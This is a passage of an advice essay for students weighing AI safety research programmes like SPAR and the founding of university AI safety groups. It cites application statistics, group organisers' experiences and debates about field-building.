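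Most projects took 5 to 20 hours a week from February 16 to May 16, or roughly 65 to 260 hours in total, so a demanding project can take more time than the 210-hour course. A student can't add 20 hours a week to a full set of courses for long. Anyone who gets a place on a larger project should drop a course or ask the mentor for a smaller role.

Getting a place in SPAR has become harder. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs it, received 6,000 applications for a later round, up from 2,400 six months before, and expected to accept well over 500 people, or roughly 10% of applicants (Kairos, 2026). An applicant who has read the mentor's work and done a small related experiment probably has better odds, because Kairos thinks many of the additional applications are weaker, but the number of strong applications has also risen.

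A rejection at these odds is weak evidence of low ability. If 1,000 of the 6,000 applicants were good enough, at least half of them would still be rejected, because there are only 500 places. Applying widely helps. Five independent applications with a 10% chance each would give a 41% chance of at least one success, but the real chance is probably lower, because whatever put off the first mentor may also put off the other four.

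A rejected student should change something before applying again. They could spend two weeks on the smallest version of the project they can manage alone, then send the result to the mentor or to a doctoral student working on the same problem. They would then have finished work to show in the next round. Applying early also helps, since SPAR's mentors reviewed spring applications as they came in and popular projects filled up fast. In the meantime, the student could approach local supervisors, who have far fewer than 6,000 applicants.

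Among those who do get in, Kairos believes the most promising now begin to have an impact within 5 to 9 months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. This would make early research worthwhile even on fairly short timelines. But the figure covers only people Kairos identified as especially promising, perhaps the top tenth of SPAR's participants, so the selection effect is strong. Kairos also thinks they moved faster mainly because they felt more urgency, and the group includes people who left university.

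### Skills that go out of date

People who favour broad foundations can make a good counterargument that research skills may go out of date before a student graduates. Mukobi knew someone without a computer science degree who joined a competitive research programme in 2023, had GPT-4 write most of the code, and did very well. Using AI to write code was an unusual advantage then, but now anyone can do it. Similarly, when GPT-3 was new, advisers could tell beginners that they might discover something just by playing with it, but far more people are looking for such discoveries now.

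A student who has learned only one method may also struggle when the field drops it, if they lack the mathematics to read papers on its replacement. Working researchers can fill some gaps as they go, but few find time for a whole course in statistical theory.

Research teaches some skills that stay useful when methods change, such as choosing a question small enough to answer, noticing when a result is too good to be true, and explaining the work to someone who doubts it. Lectures rarely give students much practice at these. But students learn them mainly from someone who criticises their work. An undergraduate who spends a year running experiments with only an AI agent, and has nobody to check them, may end up without good judgement or foundational knowledge.

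The evidence on both sides is mostly personal accounts from people who did well. These accounts support taking a lighter course load more than skipping foundations altogether, and they are a poor guide for students drawn to theory. A second-year student who spends ten hours a week on a supervised project and has to choose between operating systems and advanced statistics should probably drop operating systems.

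## The case for joining or founding a student group

University AI safety groups give students peers who can point out weak arguments and mention application deadlines for good programmes, which students who work mostly alone lack. The groups' organisers do field-building, which means bringing other people into AI safety and helping them become useful there. Advocates of field-building think a student may achieve more by bringing in several others than by spending the same hours studying.

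### What a group does in a term

Most groups build the term around an introductory reading course, which organisers often call a fellowship although it pays nothing. At Georgia Tech in 2024–25, six to eight students at a time met for 90 minutes a week over six weeks, according to Yixiong and Parv, in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*. Other activities depend on who is available to run them. Lucy and Josh, who founded the University of British Columbia's group in their final undergraduate year, ran these alongside their course:

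| Activity | Format | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory technical course | Seven sessions | 32 places for 58 applicants in the first term |
| Policy reading group | Weekly, no sign-up | About 5 |
| Programming course for safety research | Seven four-hour evenings | 15 places for 26 applicants |
| Open discussion | 90 minutes every two weeks | 6 to 9 |
| Launch event | One evening | Over 50 |

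Groups also arrange one-to-one meetings, which Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative considers the most underused tool an organiser has. Its leaders hold about four a week with newcomers, because they doubt that anyone changes career just from reading blogs and listening to speakers. Parv, for example, joined the team within about a week of having dinner with an organiser, and is now chief of staff at METR.

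Members' accounts suggest that student groups offer friends, contacts, encouragement and debate that solitary reading doesn't. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) includes several such accounts. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group at Harvard and made most of his close friends there. At a retreat he met the head of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and he thinks their conversation probably led to his job at the organization. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, remembers older Harvard students pushing him to apply for things. Catherine Brewer argued about AI with friends from Oxford's effective altruism group, and guesses that this made her take the subject seriously about six months sooner.

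Bergal admits choosing these people because their careers went well. But most members could get the benefits they describe, such as criticism, introductions and reminders about deadlines. If your friends all plan the same career, though, it can be harder to say that you doubt the plan.

### Why organise other students

Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety that has paid for many student groups. Her main argument is that students can almost double their lifetime impact by spending a little time persuading an equally talented friend to devote a career to AI safety. How true this is depends on how much good the student would have done with the time, and on how easily people change their plans.

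Four organisers who each give ten hours a week for 30 weeks spend 1,200 hours in total. If they persuade one person who would have gone into finance to spend five years on AI safety instead, the field gains about 10,000 hours of work. If that person would have joined the field anyway and the group only got them started six months earlier, the gain is about 1,000 hours. That could still be worthwhile, because an hour of professional work is usually worth more than an hour of a student's study, but it is a much weaker argument for organising.

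Running a student group also trains its organisers. In April 2026, Kairos estimated in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while programmes for other roles would train about 300. Employers told Kairos that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Generalist vacancies may draw hundreds of applications, but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements. These include knowing the field well, which is hard to learn in an unrelated office job. People typically enter generalist roles by running a strong university group.

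Kairos nevertheless estimated that the existing programmes for field-builders led to only 5 to 10 such hires a year, and described the usual path as running a group and then hoping to be hired. It was also promoting its own programme, the Generator Residency, which gives generalists three months to carry out a project. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first cohort, some of whom supported university groups. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence, agrees that the field probably needs more leaders but finds many gaps and some unreliable sources. The evidence for a shortage comes mostly from employers' own statements.

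### How to found a group

Only 37 of the top 100 American universities have an AI safety group, according to *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026). Chin and Rodskog lead the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which launched in July to find students who could start more. They name two drawbacks of founding a group. It is frightening, because the founder has to speak in public and become "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone. It also takes a lot of time, and the students best suited to it are often busy with other ambitious plans.

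A co-organiser reduces both burdens. Lucy and Josh asked around for co-organisers at relevant events, in the university's effective altruism club and in online channels. Most people they asked couldn't suggest anyone, but they soon had a team of four. Students who get stuck can book a 20-minute call with the Seeding Initiative, which helps founders look for partners, build a website and plan the first term. It started with American universities but accepts enquiries from elsewhere.

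One introductory course is enough for a first programme. After a successful launch, Lucy and Josh tried to do too much too quickly, and every programme took more time than they had planned. Founders should allow for dropout when deciding how many people to accept. Georgia Tech's technical courses kept about half of their participants and its policy courses kept 85%, so the organisers now suggest starting a technical group with 10 to 12 people and a policy group with 6 to 8. Many participants also skipped the reading. A founder can avoid this by printing a short text and giving everyone the first 25 minutes of the session to read it.

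Recruitment works best in the autumn. Georgia Tech's applications fell from 244 in the autumn to 115 in the spring, and British Columbia's from 58 to 26. A student who decides in December to found a group could therefore spend the spring reading with three or four friends, find a co-organiser among them, and launch in September. Yixiong and Parv found mailing lists for particular majors and degree levels most effective. Josh built a website in less than a day. At the launch event, three people offered to help, and two of them later joined the core team.

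Founders should arrange rooms and funding before term starts. Lucy and Josh avoided the paperwork of becoming an official club, then struggled to book venues all year. Their dinners cost 10 to 13 Canadian dollars a head, so weekly dinners for ten people over seven weeks would cost 700 to 910 dollars. The Pathfinder fellowship, which Kairos runs for organisers of university groups, can pay for this. Under its 2025 terms, a new group received 500 US dollars initially and more once the organisers had drafted a budget with an experienced mentor. Fellows also got a library of guides and regular calls with that mentor. Some graduate organisers could receive a stipend, but undergraduates shouldn't count on one. Founders should check the current terms and deadline before the summer.

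Founders also need a successor, ideally one who has helped for a term before taking over. Lucy and Josh knew from the start that they would soon graduate, but still found the handover hard. A sixth-former can run the same kind of course on a smaller scale, with a teacher, a free classroom and no grant.

### What the results show

Georgia Tech's group placed more than 15 members in paid fellowships and full-time roles in 2025–26. The organisers credit their introductory courses, which help them find people, and the time they then spend meeting a few exceptional members individually and recommending them for projects and workshops. They also credit professionalism, including working QR codes and food that arrives on time, because the group competes with prestigious employers for students' attention.

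They call it an outlier year, and some of their other efforts failed. Of about 40 people who joined intensive programming groups, only two still work with the initiative, and only two of six in-house research projects are likely to produce something publishable. Only about 40% of the people the courses accepted were undergraduates. The rest were master's students, doctoral students and non-students, so a second-year undergraduate can't infer much about their own chances from the fifteen placements.

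The founders of the British Columbia group know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety. This exceeded their hope of getting one to three students excited about the field, but Josh had expected more because he thought strong arguments about AI risk would be enough to change many students' plans. In an anonymous survey, participants in the first technical course rated how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Answers differed little between the first session, with 22 responses, and the seventh, with 16, and even a small rise could come from less keen students leaving. Nobody did the optional project offered over reading break, and a later mini-hackathon attracted two people.

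Kairos used an AI agent to search for former participants from all its programmes, checked the results by hand, and found around 80 people in full-time roles at core AI safety organisations. It believes a large share of them are there mainly because of its programmes, partly since many had taken part in no other AI safety programme. But it doesn't report how many participants it searched for, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The total also combines student organisers with people who did research through SPAR.

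Kairos estimates that promising people take 5 to 9 months to start having an impact, but this covers perhaps the top 30% of Pathfinder's organisers. The estimate may also be too low because it reflects only people who have already succeeded. Someone who joined a year ago and will need three years, for example, isn't counted yet.

Chin and Rodskog cite a 2023 survey by Bergal's team in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers. Respondents were asked for their four most important influences, with no suggested answers, and 82 of 329 (25%) named a university group. 80,000 Hours came second with 20%.

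The ranking is accurate, but it is weaker evidence for founding an AI safety group today than it seems. Bergal notes that her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations, and that people answering a funder's survey may have had its grantees in mind. The answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism groups. The survey also covered only people already working on these risks or likely to do so, and therefore left out group members who went into unrelated careers.

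None of these results has a comparison group, so the selection effect could explain much of them. Georgia Tech's organisers report that almost everyone who went on to a competitive fellowship had shown early interest in AI safety. That is a good reason for organisers to concentrate on such people, but it also suggests that some would have got a fellowship without the group.

A popular group could run a better test by drawing lots among applicants it considers equally promising, then checking two years later how many of those admitted and how many of those turned away work in the field. Georgia Tech's group, for example, turned away about 90 of its 150 technical applicants in autumn 2025, and its organisers admit that they missed several great ones. With 30 people admitted, 30 turned away and perhaps three successes in total, one university's result would be mostly due to chance, so several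 groups would have to pool their data.

### Objections and replies

Organising a group takes time away from learning. In a comment on *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, written in early 2025, someone who had started a college club regretted much of the time it took. They thought their direct work since then had achieved significantly more and wished they had started it sooner. The post says that the most impactful careers from student groups have often been the organisers' own, and concludes that organisers should protect their own development.

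Lucy, for instance, did a full-time fellowship in London during the second term while the rest of the team ran the programmes. An organiser can also build a reading group around papers they need to read anyway. A student who already has a supervised research project should probably lead one weekly discussion and leave the budget to someone who wants practice running things.

More worryingly, groups may train people who go on to make AI more powerful. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* responds with invented numbers. If 10,000 people work on AI capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a programme that adds 500 people to each side lowers the ratio of capabilities to safety workers from 10:1 to 7:1. Another commenter reports that among alumni of MATS, a selective mentored research programme, those working in safety outnumber those working in capabilities by about 8:1.

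But those 500 extra capabilities researchers could also bring dangerous systems closer, so the ratio isn't all that matters. Safety research can itself help companies move faster. One critic argues that past efforts to interest people in AI risk contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so may have done more harm than good. Bergal thinks the world would otherwise be facing the same risks with less understanding of them. She adds that AI now gets so much money from elsewhere that field-building can't speed it up much. Her second point is the stronger one for a student group, since AI companies have no trouble finding graduates without its help. Still, the MATS figures come from people who had already chosen safety research, and nobody has published similar figures for student groups. Organisers should at least spend a session on whether to work for an AI company.

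Some campuses also have little interest in catastrophic risk. Students often join a general AI club to improve their job prospects, and may not welcome a talk on extinction. Lucy and Josh welcomed people with any concern about AI, from deepfakes to autonomous weapons, and found that members worried about extinction were consistently in the minority. They advise founders who care most about catastrophic risks to start small and expand once they have established that focus. General clubs can still be good places to recruit. When Georgia Tech's organisers ran a safety track at the university's main AI hackathon, about half of the people who submitted a project later took the introductory course or became active members.

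For student groups that expect short AI timelines, *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* recommends recruiting graduate students and skilled researchers first, because they could contribute within two or three years. It also recommends approaching professors. Yixiong and Parv similarly estimated that a good first-year needs at least two years to gain enough technical skill for industry, while most graduate students only need to redirect their research. Organisers at Georgia Tech later met about eight professors, which led to several projects and a free room, but those at the University of British Columbia found it hard to interest professors.

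One commenter on the strategy replied that people with little experience have often produced some of the best safety work, and thought undergraduates would often be more promising than graduate students over two years. Bergal has seen some university students do useful work within a year. An organiser at the University of Chicago is less optimistic, and thinks that giving first-years their first research experience may save them about a year, but that they still need three or more years to reach a good research organisation, so this helps mainly if timelines are longer than five years.

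If AI takes over research sooner than that, groups will achieve more by helping members go into policy, communications or running projects than by training new researchers. A student who expects this to happen within a year or two has little reason to spend the spring preparing to launch a group in September, but could still join an existing one in January and offer to help.
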